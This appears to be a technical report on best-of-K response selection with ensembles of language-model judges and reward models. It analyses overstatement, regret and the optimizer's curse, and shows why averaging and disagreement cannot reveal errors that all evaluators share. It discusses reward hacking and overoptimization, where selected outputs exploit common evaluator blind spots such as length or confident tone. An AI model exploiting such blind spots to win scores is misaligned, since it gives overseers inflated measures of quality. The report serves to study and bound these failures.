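# Best-of-K selection with ensembles of language-model judges and reward models: how shared evaluator errors are exploited, and what can be guaranteed

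## Best-of-K selection and why the winning score is too high

Best-of-K selection is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A system sends the same prompt to the model K times, scores each response with a second model, and returns the response with the highest score. Many papers call this best-of-N or best-of-n, and some call it rejection sampling or reranking. Because it needs no training and all K responses can be generated at once, it has become a standard way to use extra computation at answering time to get better answers. Developers also train models on the selected responses. For example, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on responses picked by best-of-n (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

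The second model, the evaluator, stands in for a human grader. It can be a judge or a reward model. A judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. For example, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, told OpenAI's GPT-5 to rate the response from 0 to 100, considering its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to reply with a single integer. A reward model is a pretrained language model whose word-predicting layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It is trained on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and it learns to give that one the larger number. This training uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 50 to every score would change nothing, and the scale has no natural zero.

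All evaluators make mistakes, and reward models are trained on noisy labels. Human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60 to 75% of pairs, according to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators into one, which can reduce the effect of any one evaluator's mistakes. The usual method is to put the scores on a common scale and take their mean. If one reward model overrates long answers and the others do not, averaging dilutes the error. But Coste and colleagues point out that this protects only partially against even a single faulty evaluator, because one large overestimate still raises the mean. Averaging also helps less when the evaluators make the same mistakes.

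### Quality, overstatement and regret

The scores are meant to measure a response's target quality, written q. On a math problem, q might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an essay, it might be the rating a careful reader would give. The error on a response is its score minus q.

Overstatement is the winner's combined score minus its target quality, or how much too good the chosen response looks. Regret is the target quality of the best of the K candidates minus that of the winner, or how much quality the system lost by its choice. Regret can stay the same while overstatement changes. Landesberg imagines four candidates with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and a judge that gives all four the same score. The system then picks the winner at random, so the winner's expected quality is about 0.74 and the expected regret is about 0.16. That regret doesn't depend on the common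 score, but the overstatement does. If the common score is 0.95, the winner looks on average about 0.21 better than it is, and if the common score is 0.60, the winner looks worse than it is.

Reward hacking is a broad term for behavior that earns a high score in a way that the people who set up the scoring would not endorse, such as padding an answer because the evaluator favors length. Overoptimization is a measurable pattern in which, as search continues, the score keeps rising while target quality improves for a time and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to map this pattern systematically. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference-time reward hacking" only for a fall in quality caused by increasing K alone, which this report calls overoptimization.

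### The optimizer's curse

The winning score can be too high even when the evaluator is unbiased and no model has learned to game it. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the option's true value plus an error, so picking the highest estimate favors large positive errors as well as high true values.

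In their illustration, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by an average of 0.85.

The effect shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate by 0.54 on average (the paper had said 0.22), and the choice is the truly best option 73% of the time. With true values three standard deviations apart, the average shortfall is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. The overestimate is therefore largest when the options are close in value and the choice matters least. This makes it less of a problem for someone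 who only wants a good response than for someone who wants to know how good the response is.

### A worked example

The same reasoning gives exact formulas for best-of-K selection if we assume normal distributions. Let each candidate's target quality q be an independent draw from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the error e on its score be a separate, independent draw from N(0, v). The score s = q + e then has variance 1 + v. Only the variance of the final error matters here, so s can come from one evaluator or from the mean of several.

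One more quantity is necessary: M_K, the average value of the largest of K independent standard normal draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for it, which for the largest draw reads

M_K = K · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The integral runs over all real x, and a computer evaluates it easily. M_2 is about 0.56, M_4 about 1.03 and M_32 about 2.07, so the growth is slow.

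The scores are normal with standard deviation √(1+v), so the winning score averages M_K·√(1+v). Next comes the quality behind a given score. Quality and error contribute to the score in proportion to their variances, 1 to v, so a candidate with score s has an average quality of s/(1+v). The other candidates' scores carry no further information about this one's quality, because the draws are independent, and the rule therefore holds for the winner too. The winner's quality averages

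M_K·√(1+v) / (1+v) = M_K / √(1+v).

Subtracting this from the winning score gives the mean overstatement:

M_K·√(1+v) − M_K/√(1+v) = v·M_K / √(1+v).

The best of the K candidates has an average quality of M_K, so the mean regret is

M_K · (1 − 1/√(1+v)).

When K = 32 and v = 1, so that error varies as much as quality does, the winning score averages 2.93. The winner's quality averages 1.46, and the remaining 1.46 is overstatement. The highest quality among the 32 candidates averages 2.07, which leaves a regret of 0.61. The evaluator's errors still average zero over all 32 candidates, so the 31 losers are underrated by about 0.05 each on average.

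| K | v | Winning score | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 4 | 4.63 | 0.93 | 3.70 | 1.14 |

The row with v = 0.25 corresponds to averaging the scores of four evaluators whose errors are independent and each have variance 1.

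The ratio of the winner's quality to the best candidate's quality is 1/√(1+v), which is exactly the correlation between score and quality and does not depend on K. Landesberg derives this result, as do *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), which studies video models, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), which describes the correlation as an exchange rate between computing and capability. At v = 1 the correlation is 0.71, and by the formula a system needs about 28 candidates to match what a perfect evaluator would get from 8.

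How well these numbers hold outside the normal model depends on the source of the evaluator's error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, obtain the same split between real gain and luck for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test set. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's measured advantage that remained on fresh test items differed from their normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average. The error there comes mostly from which items happened to be in the test set, which is about as close to independent noise as real data get. Learned evaluators also have systematic blind spots. In a synthetic test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, selecting with an evaluator whose measured correlation was about 0.50 achieved only about 0.32 of a perfect evaluator's value at K = 4,096, because its errors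 had a structure that search could find. The normal model is therefore best read as describing evaluators whose errors lack such structure.

Overstatement and regret also differ in how easily one can repair them. If v is known, dividing every score by 1 + v removes the overstatement entirely: the winning score in the example drops from 2.93 to 1.46, which is right on average. The regret stays at 0.61, since the division leaves the order of the candidates alone. Landesberg states the general fact that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes which candidate comes first. Better calibration can make the reported score honest, but choosing better takes an evaluator that ranks better. (Learning v is a problem of its own, because it requires some measure of quality from outside the ensemble.)

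### Overstatement is not overoptimization

In the first three rows of the table, every quantity grows with K. The winner's true quality doubles from 0.73 to 1.46 as K goes from 4 to 32. Regret also doubles, because the best available candidate improves faster than the chosen one. In this model, raising K from 4 to 32 therefore produces better responses, but their scores are further from their true quality. Since M_K has no upper limit, the winner's true quality keeps improving as K grows, and the only reason to limit K is the compute required.

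So an inflated winning score is not evidence that search has gone too far. Gao and colleagues used a similar formula to show that when true reward and independent noise are both normal, expected true reward rises linearly with the score. In their experiments, however, true reward began to fall, and they concluded that something other than this kind of noise must be responsible. They thought the main cause was responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gui and colleagues prove that when true quality is bounded, independent normal error never makes expected quality fall as K grows, whatever the distribution of true quality, but that errors with heavier tails can.

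### How much search is K candidates?

Comparing experiments calls for a measure of how hard a system has searched. The customary one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the model's ordinary distribution. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is after selection than before. For best-of-K selection the standard formula is

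KL = log K − (K−1)/K,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The formula follows from ranks alone. Each response has a rank u, the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of K draws, u has density K·u^(K−1), which is concentrated near 1. With K = 32, half of all winners come from the top 2.1% of responses by score. The KL divergence is the average of log(K·u^(K−1)) over winners, which equals log K + (K − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/K, so the divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K.

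Four candidates amount to 0.64 nats, 32 candidates to 2.50 nats, and 1,000 candidates to 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats. Except at small K, each doubling of K adds about 0.7 nats, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples as the last.

Papers long presented the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) includes it in a table of such bounds. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the K draws, as with long free text, but inaccurate when there are few possible responses. For a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as K increases.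 Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-K for a similar gain. They advise against using KL to compare how much the two methods optimize.

### Errors that every candidate shares

An evaluator error that is the same for all K candidates does not change which one is selected. Suppose an evaluator adds one point to every response to a medical prompt. In the example with K = 32 and v = 1, the winning score rises from 2.93 to 3.93 and the overstatement from 1.46 to 2.46, but the regret remains 0.61 because the same candidate wins.

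In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) write each evaluator's calibrated score for a prompt x and a response a as the sum of the target quality q(x, a), an offset b(x) that depends only on the prompt, and an error e(x, a) that depends on the response. Each evaluator may have its own offset. The average offset adds in full to the overstatement but cancels from the regret, because regret compares two responses to the same prompt. The same cancellation appears in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026), which covers choosing the best of several models by a shared test. Adding the same constant to every model's score does not change the selection bias.

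Offsets still mislead anyone who checks an evaluator by pooling many prompts. If an evaluator's scores and the reference labels are both lower on hard prompts than on easy ones, they correlate well even when the evaluator can barely distinguish between two responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, which has four candidate responses for each of 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference labels. The correlation between judge and labels was 0.47 over the whole set and 0.27 within prompts, and only the within-prompt correlation is relevant to best-of-K selection, which compares responses to the same prompt.

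Evaluators can also share an error that is specific to one response. Such an error raises that response's score relative to the other candidates, so it can decide the winner, and averaging the evaluators' scores does not remove it.

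## What averaging removes and what disagreement can show

How much averaging helps depends on how much error the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab's model gives a formula for the error that remains after averaging and shows why agreement among evaluators is weak evidence that they are right.

The model requires scores on a common scale, so Afrin and Shihab first shift and rescale each evaluator's raw scores, using data that they set aside for this purpose. The calibrated score of evaluator j for response a to prompt x is then, as before, the sum of quality, a prompt offset and a response-specific error:

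r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a).

For every prompt, e_j averages zero over the generating model's responses, because the offset b_j absorbs any constant part. If every evaluator overrates answers that contain citations, that mistake is part of e_j.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each of J evaluators has errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two different evaluators. The mean error is ē = (e_1 + … + e_J)/J, and its variance is 1/J² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J−1) covariances, which average ρσ². Therefore

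Var(ē) = (1/J²) · [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²] = σ² · (1/J + (J−1)ρ/J).

If the evaluators' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the average error is σ²/J, so four evaluators cut it to a quarter. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance stays at σ² however many evaluators are added. For correlations in between, it falls toward ρσ² as J grows but stays above it.

The effective panel size is the number of independent evaluators that would average out error equally well. Setting σ²/J_eff equal to the variance above gives

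J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as J grows. If ρ = 0.5, a thousand evaluators are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Survey statisticians apply the same correction when they interview several members of one household. Among language-model judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 in a group of ten, which makes the ten worth about 3.5, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a panel of nine at about two.

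We can use the normal model from the worked example to calculate the losses from these variances. Suppose quality and each evaluator's error both have variance 1, and the system picks from 32 candidates.

| Evaluators | ρ | Effective panel size | v = Var(ē) | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
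| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from one evaluator to four raises the winner's quality by 0.16, and going from four to infinitely many adds only 0.07 more. A system with four evaluators could get that 0.07 with less compute by drawing about 40 candidates instead of 32. Even an unlimited ensemble has more than half the overstatement of a single evaluator. Four independent evaluators do better than any number of evaluators with a correlation of 0.5.

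The effective panel size compares an ensemble with its average member, which can mislead when some members are much better than others. Suppose two evaluators have independent errors with variances 1 and 4. Their mean has an error variance of 1.25, half the average of the two variances, so the effective panel size is a full 2 under Afrin and Shihab's version of the measure for unequal evaluators. But the better evaluator alone has an error variance of 1 and would choose better responses than the pair. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the variance to 0.8, but setting them requires knowing how accurate each evaluator is.

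### Disagreement is the part that averaging cancels

For a single response, the J errors form a vector that splits into two perpendicular parts. The first has the mean error ē in every position, so it is a multiple of the all-ones vector (1, …, 1). The second contains each evaluator's departure from the mean, e_j − ē, and these departures cancel in the average. For example, errors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 split into (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0, −0.3). The ensemble's score is therefore off by 0.6, but comparing the evaluators' scores reveals only the departures.

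Disagreement, written D, is the average squared departure of the evaluators' calibrated scores from their mean. Quality is the same for all of them, so it drops out. If their prompt offsets are also equal, what remains is the average of (e_j − ē)², which is 0.06 in the example. Averaged over responses, this is the evaluators' error variance minus the variance of the mean error:

E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ² · (J−1)(1−ρ)/J.

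So the error variance of the individual evaluators is exactly the sum of the variance that survives averaging and the expected disagreement. With four evaluators, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance that survives averaging is 0.625 and the expected disagreement is 0.375. For evaluators of a given accuracy, more disagreement means a more accurate ensemble, although people usually read disagreement as a sign of lower accuracy.

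Disagreement can be low when risk is high, as two ensembles of four evaluators show. Each evaluator's error is e_j = c + u_j, where c is a common-mode error, identical for all evaluators, and the u_j are independent of c and of each other. In an ensemble whose members all overrate a confident tone, c might have variance 0.9 and each u_j variance 0.1. Expected disagreement is then only 0.075, but the mean error has variance 0.925. With 32 candidates, overstatement averages 1.38 and regret 0.58. In an ensemble whose members have unrelated quirks, c is zero and each u_j has variance 1. Expected disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.75, but overstatement averages only 0.46 and regret 0.22.

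In this model, if the errors are normal, disagreement does not help identify the particular responses on which an ensemble is wrong. The covariance of ē with e_j and the variance of ē are both Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so ē is uncorrelated with every departure e_j − ē, and for normal variables that means independent. A response to which four evaluators give nearly the same score is therefore just as likely to have a large mean error as one on which their scores are far apart.

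Disagreement can help with individual responses only if the size of the errors varies from response to response and the shared and separate errors grow together. That could happen if all evaluators become less reliable on text unlike their training data. Methods that mark down responses for disagreement rely on something like this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the measured uncertainty, which includes ensemble disagreement, bounds the reward's error. A mistake that every evaluator makes to the same degree breaks that bound.

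Disagreement can also come from prompt offsets, which don't affect selection. Afrin and Shihab's general formula for expected disagreement therefore has an extra term for differences between the evaluators' offsets. Reward models are especially prone to these differences because their scales have no natural zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, warns that arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation across an ensemble.

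### Disagreement as a guide to error in practice

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested early on whether disagreement between reward models shows where they are wrong. They built every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiment. They gave each member its own randomly initialized final layer, then trained the whole network on a different random half of the data, which consisted of human choices between two summaries of a text.

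Gleave and Irving first used disagreement to decide which pairs of summaries to have labeled. If models disagree where there are gaps in what they have learned, labels for the pairs they disagree on should improve them more than labels for random pairs. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated-robotics and Atari tasks they tried. But with 4,096 labels, Gleave and Irving's reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

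This might have meant only that they had used the disagreement badly, so they also measured how well it tracked error. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error on each pair. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variance in error.

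Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too much alike because they all started from one pretrained model. In the decomposition, a flaw inherited from that model would be part of the error that all members share. They suggested training several language models from scratch. The models they tested were tiny by current standards and the only task was summarization, so the correlations are of historical interest, but ensembles are still built from a single pretrained model. *RewardUQ* describes as common an approach whose members share even more, since each is a small output network on top of the same pretrained model.

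Later work examines why the models in such ensembles disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten identically trained reward models gave different scores to the same responses, and attributed this to limited data and the randomness of training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes the case closest to an ensemble trained once on a single dataset. In that case, disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines how much the models disagree, so a developer could change that setting and get a different uncertainty estimate from the same data.

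*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the term "high-consensus blind spots" for cases in which most judges agree on a wrong verdict. Its risk measure, SCUR, separated right from wrong verdicts better than the alternatives did when at least 80% of the judges agreed, and also among items with identical votes. SCUR must therefore use information beyond those votes. Shared mistakes do sometimes leave signs, but correct labels were needed to show that these signs were related to error.

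### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores can never settle the matter by themselves. Take any function h(x, a) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

q′ = q + h, and e_j′ = e_j − h for every j.

The h cancels, so q′ + b_j + e_j′ equals the old score r_j for every evaluator and every response. The new errors still average zero, so they also satisfy the model. The departures e_j′ − ē′ equal e_j − ē, so disagreement is unchanged. But the mean error has changed from ē to ē − h. Since the scores are identical in both cases, no calculation on them can determine which mean error is the real one.

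For example, suppose h is proportional to the difference between a response's length and the average length for its prompt. Longer responses may be better, in which case the evaluators are right to score them higher. Or length may add nothing, in which case every evaluator overrates longer responses. The scores, the agreement between evaluators and the selected response are the same in both cases.

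The worked example gives an idea of the stakes. With four evaluators and ρ = 0.5, the scores of any two evaluators have a covariance of 1.5, of which quality contributes 1 and shared error 0.5. Other ways of dividing the 1.5 lead to exactly the same distribution of scores:

| Variance of quality | Variance of shared error | Winning score | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
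| 1.5 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.64 | 0.81 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

Expected disagreement is 0.375 in all three rows. Collecting scores on more prompts would make the estimate of the 1.5 more precise, but neither that nor adding evaluators with the same error would show how much of it comes from quality and how much from shared error. The result can be even worse than in the bottom row. If h is such that quality falls by a point whenever the mean score rises by a point, the ensemble always picks the worst candidate. Nobody would believe this of a serious ensemble, but the reason is past comparisons with human labels or exact answers, which are information from outside the scores.

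The same problem affects judges that compare two responses at a time. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a judge's preference for elaborate answers can be corrected by fitting a statistical model with a quality value for each response and a coefficient for elaboration. Raising the quality value of every elaborate response by δ and lowering the coefficient by δ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgments, every value of the coefficient fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

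The "debiased" scores from such a model thus depend on the fitting procedure's assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps when this is roughly true and does harm when better answers also tend to be more elaborate. They could separate quality from bias by showing judges terse and elaborate versions of the same content. This works because the experimenter assumes the two versions are equally good, which the judge's choices alone could not establish, however many were collected.

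### What CARE assumes in order to recover shared errors

The proof allows any h. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the form that shared errors can take, and proves that under these restrictions one can recover them from scores without correct labels. The method treats quality and each source of shared error, called a confounder, as hidden factors that influence the evaluators' scores. Length is a typical confounder. The method has two versions with different assumptions.

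CARE-SVD uses only the covariances between evaluators' scores and assumes that scores and hidden factors are jointly normal. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows how two evaluators' scores are related after one accounts for all the others. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular evaluators, and a low-rank part, for a small number of hidden factors. This requires that there really are few direct links and few factors, along with technical conditions that keep the two parts distinguishable. To recover the individual factors, CARE-SVD needs further assumptions:

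- The hidden factors have no direct links to one another, and their strengths differ.
- Their patterns of influence across the evaluators are orthogonal. The simplest case is one in which each evaluator responds to a single factor.

Without orthogonality, many different mixtures of the factors produce the same covariances. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors, as long as the factors' strengths are well separated.

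I don't think orthogonality is plausible for the errors that matter most here.

In Afrin and Shihab's model, quality has the same weight in every calibrated score, and so does a common-mode error. Their patterns of weights across evaluators are therefore identical rather than orthogonal, and the two merge into a single factor. CARE-SVD can find an error that only some evaluators make, but it cannot separate quality from an error that all of them make equally.

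An experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates the kind of error it can find. Ten language models, two human raters and two simple programs, one of which responded to length, scored answers to questions. CARE-SVD recovered a factor with a weight of 0.74 on the length program and 0.60 on a small Gemma model. No other evaluator had a weight above 0.3 in absolute value. The length bias in these two evaluators was detectable because the others ignored length.

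After separating the factors, one still has to decide which of them represents quality. CARE-SVD picks the strongest, assuming that quality causes most of the variation that evaluators share, so it picks a confounder if one is stronger than quality. When Zhao and colleagues simulated this case, with eight of every twelve score features responding only to the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance as the confounder grew. They also suggest choosing the factor that influences competent evaluators most evenly, but a common-mode error would pass that test too. Their remaining option is to use a small set of human ratings.

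CARE-Tensor treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables, which gives four combinations. It needs three groups of evaluators whose scores are independent across groups once the combination is known, and the four combinations must produce sufficiently distinct patterns of average scores. The average product of three scores, one from each group, then contains information that covariances lack, and it determines the four patterns. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate in the simulation with the dominant confounder, but the experimenters supplied the correct grouping and used a small labeled sample to work out which patterns meant high quality. The patterns would not be distinct if the confounder raised every score by as much as quality does, because a bad answer with the confounder would then have the same average scores as a good answer without it.

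Zhao and colleagues also used labels in CARE's benchmark tests, choosing the method's settings by its performance on a labeled 15% of the data. This is sensible practice, but the tests therefore do not show how well the method works without labels.

Designers of psychological tests have long faced the same problem of separating a trait from the biases of the instruments that measure it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, builds on that work and proves that outside reference measures do not help when a bias affects all the judges and references equally, because the estimate then counts the bias as quality without any warning. Sunkavalli's own method assumes a single shared error that affects all judges equally, which implies that every pair of judges has the same covariance. This assumption failed a test on both real panels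 in the paper, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers. Unequal covariances rule out that simple method but can help CARE, which can separate only factors that affect some evaluators more than others.

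## Bounds on overstatement and regret for a fixed number of candidates

It is impossible to tell from scores alone how much error the evaluators share. But if there is some outside reason to believe that the ensemble's error is rarely large, Afrin and Shihab's main theorem converts a limit on that error into limits on overstatement and regret for a search over K candidates. The theorem does not require knowing which responses the ensemble overrates.

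### The theorem

Let z_k be the evaluators' mean error on candidate k, so that the candidate's combined score is q_k + b̄ + z_k, where b̄ is the average prompt offset. The theorem assumes that each z_k is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some number v,

E[exp(λ·z_k)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ.

A normal variable with mean 0 and variance v satisfies this with equality. Any other variable that satisfies it takes large values about as rarely as that normal variable does. We call v a variance proxy. Afrin and Shihab state the assumption jointly for all J evaluators' errors, using a J × J matrix Γ, and v is then the average of Γ's J² entries. If the errors are normal, Γ is their covariance matrix and v is Var(ē).

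The theorem gives four bounds for a single prompt:

| | On average, at most | With probability at least 1 − δ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | b̄ + √(2v·log K) | b̄ + √(2v·log(K/δ)) |
| Regret | 2√(2v·log K) | 2√(2v·log(2K/δ)) |

With v = 1, K = 32 and no offset, expected overstatement is at most 2.63 and expected regret at most 5.27. Increasing K to 64 raises these bounds by less than 10%, to 2.88 and 5.77. Doubling the bounds would take 32⁴ candidates, which is more than a million. The failure probability δ is also inside the logarithm, so the high-probability bound grows slowly as δ shrinks. With 32 candidates, overstatement stays below 3.59 with probability 95% and below 4.56 with probability 99.9%.

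The bounds are more sensitive to v than to K. Halving v offsets an increase from 32 to 1,024 candidates.

### Why it holds

The proof first bounds the largest error among the K candidates. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(λ·E[max z_k]) ≤ E[exp(λ·max z_k)].

The exponential of the largest error is one of the K numbers exp(λ·z_k). All of these are positive, so it is at most their sum. By assumption each has an expectation of at most exp(λ²v/2), and therefore

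exp(λ·E[max z_k]) ≤ K·exp(λ²v/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max z_k] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

This is true for every positive λ. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·log K / v), where its two terms are equal and add up to √(2v·log K). The winner's overstatement is b̄ plus its own error, and that error is at most the largest error, so the first bound follows.

For regret, let w be the candidate that the ensemble selects and m the candidate with the highest quality. The ensemble preferred w, and the offset is the same for both, so

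q_w + z_w ≥ q_m + z_m.

Rearranging gives q_m − q_w ≤ z_w − z_m, where the left side is the regret and the right side is at most the largest error minus the smallest. The assumption also covers negative λ, so the same argument applies to −z_k and shows that the smallest error is on average at least −√(2v·log K). Subtracting this from the bound on the largest error gives the factor of 2 in the regret bound.

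The high-probability bounds come from limiting the chance that any error is large. Markov's inequality, applied to exp(λ·z_k) with λ = t/v, shows that z_k exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2v). The chance that at least one of the K errors exceeds t is therefore at most K·exp(−t²/2v). Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(2v·log(K/δ)). For regret, both very high and very low errors matter, so there are 2K events instead of K.

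The proofs do not require the candidates to be independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations however the terms are related, and the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the same proof for the maximum of any sub-Gaussian variables and also note that independence is not needed. The bounds therefore cover a system that asks the model for 32 deliberately different answers in a single reply. If all 32 candidates are identical, the largest error averages zero, so the bound holds but is loose. Some kinds of dependence make the largest error slightly higher on average than independence does. For 32 standard normal errors, the largest averages 2.07 if they are independent and at most 2.25 under any dependence.

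Tighter bounds hold if the candidates are independent draws from the same model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that changing the distribution of responses can raise the average of a sub-Gaussian reward by at most √(2v·KL), where KL is the divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The same inequality applies to the ensemble's error. Since the divergence for best-of-K selection is at most log K − (K−1)/K, that expression can replace log K in both bounds on expected values. For K = 32 and v = 1, the bounds fall from 2.63 to 2.23 and from 5.27 to 4.47.

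### How far the bounds are from typical losses

The normal model from the worked example shows how much room the theorem leaves. Here v = 1, quality also has variance 1, and error is independent of quality:

| K | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 5.27 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 5.77 | 0.69 |
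| 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.29 | 7.43 | 0.95 |

Afrin and Shihab simulated this model with 1, 2, 4 or 8 evaluators, six error correlations from 0 to 0.9, and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates, for a total of 120 settings with 50,000 prompts each. Every evaluator's error had variance 1 and combined a part common to all evaluators with a part of its own. No average exceeded its bound in any setting. The largest ratio of observed value to bound was 0.787 for the error envelope (the largest error among the K candidates), 0.557 for overstatement and 0.116 for regret.

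The formulas from the worked example give almost exactly these numbers. The largest of K independent normal errors averages M_K·√v, so its ratio to the bound is

M_K / √(2·log K),

which does not depend on v. It grows with K and equals 0.786 at K = 32. For overstatement the ratio is smaller by a factor of √(v/(1+v)). In the simulation v is never above 1, its value for a single evaluator, and there the ratio is 0.786 × 0.707 = 0.556. For regret the ratio is

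½ · 0.786 · (1 − 1/√(1+v)) / √v,

which is 0.115 at v = 1. The remaining differences of about 0.001 are sampling error. The simulation is thus a check on the algebra and the code. As Afrin and Shihab note, it is no evidence that real evaluators have errors of this kind.

Some of the slack disappears as K grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyzes best-of-K selection in a normal model, cites the classical result that the gap between M_K and √(2·log K) shrinks to zero. The gap shrinks slowly, and at K = 1,000, M_K is still only 0.87 times √(2·log K).

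Most of the slack in the regret bound comes instead from allowing for the worst case, in which the winner has the largest error and the best candidate has the most negative one. If errors are independent of quality, the best candidate's error averages zero, so expected regret is at most the winner's average error and the bound halves to √(2v·log K).

The winner also may not have the largest error, since its quality helps it win. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that takes this into account. They study analysts who look at many results and report the most interesting one, but the same mathematics applies here. For candidates of given quality, the winner's average error is at most √(2v·I), where I is the mutual information between the errors and the winner's identity. I measures how much the selection depends on the errors. Since I is at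 most log K, this result implies the theorem's bound.

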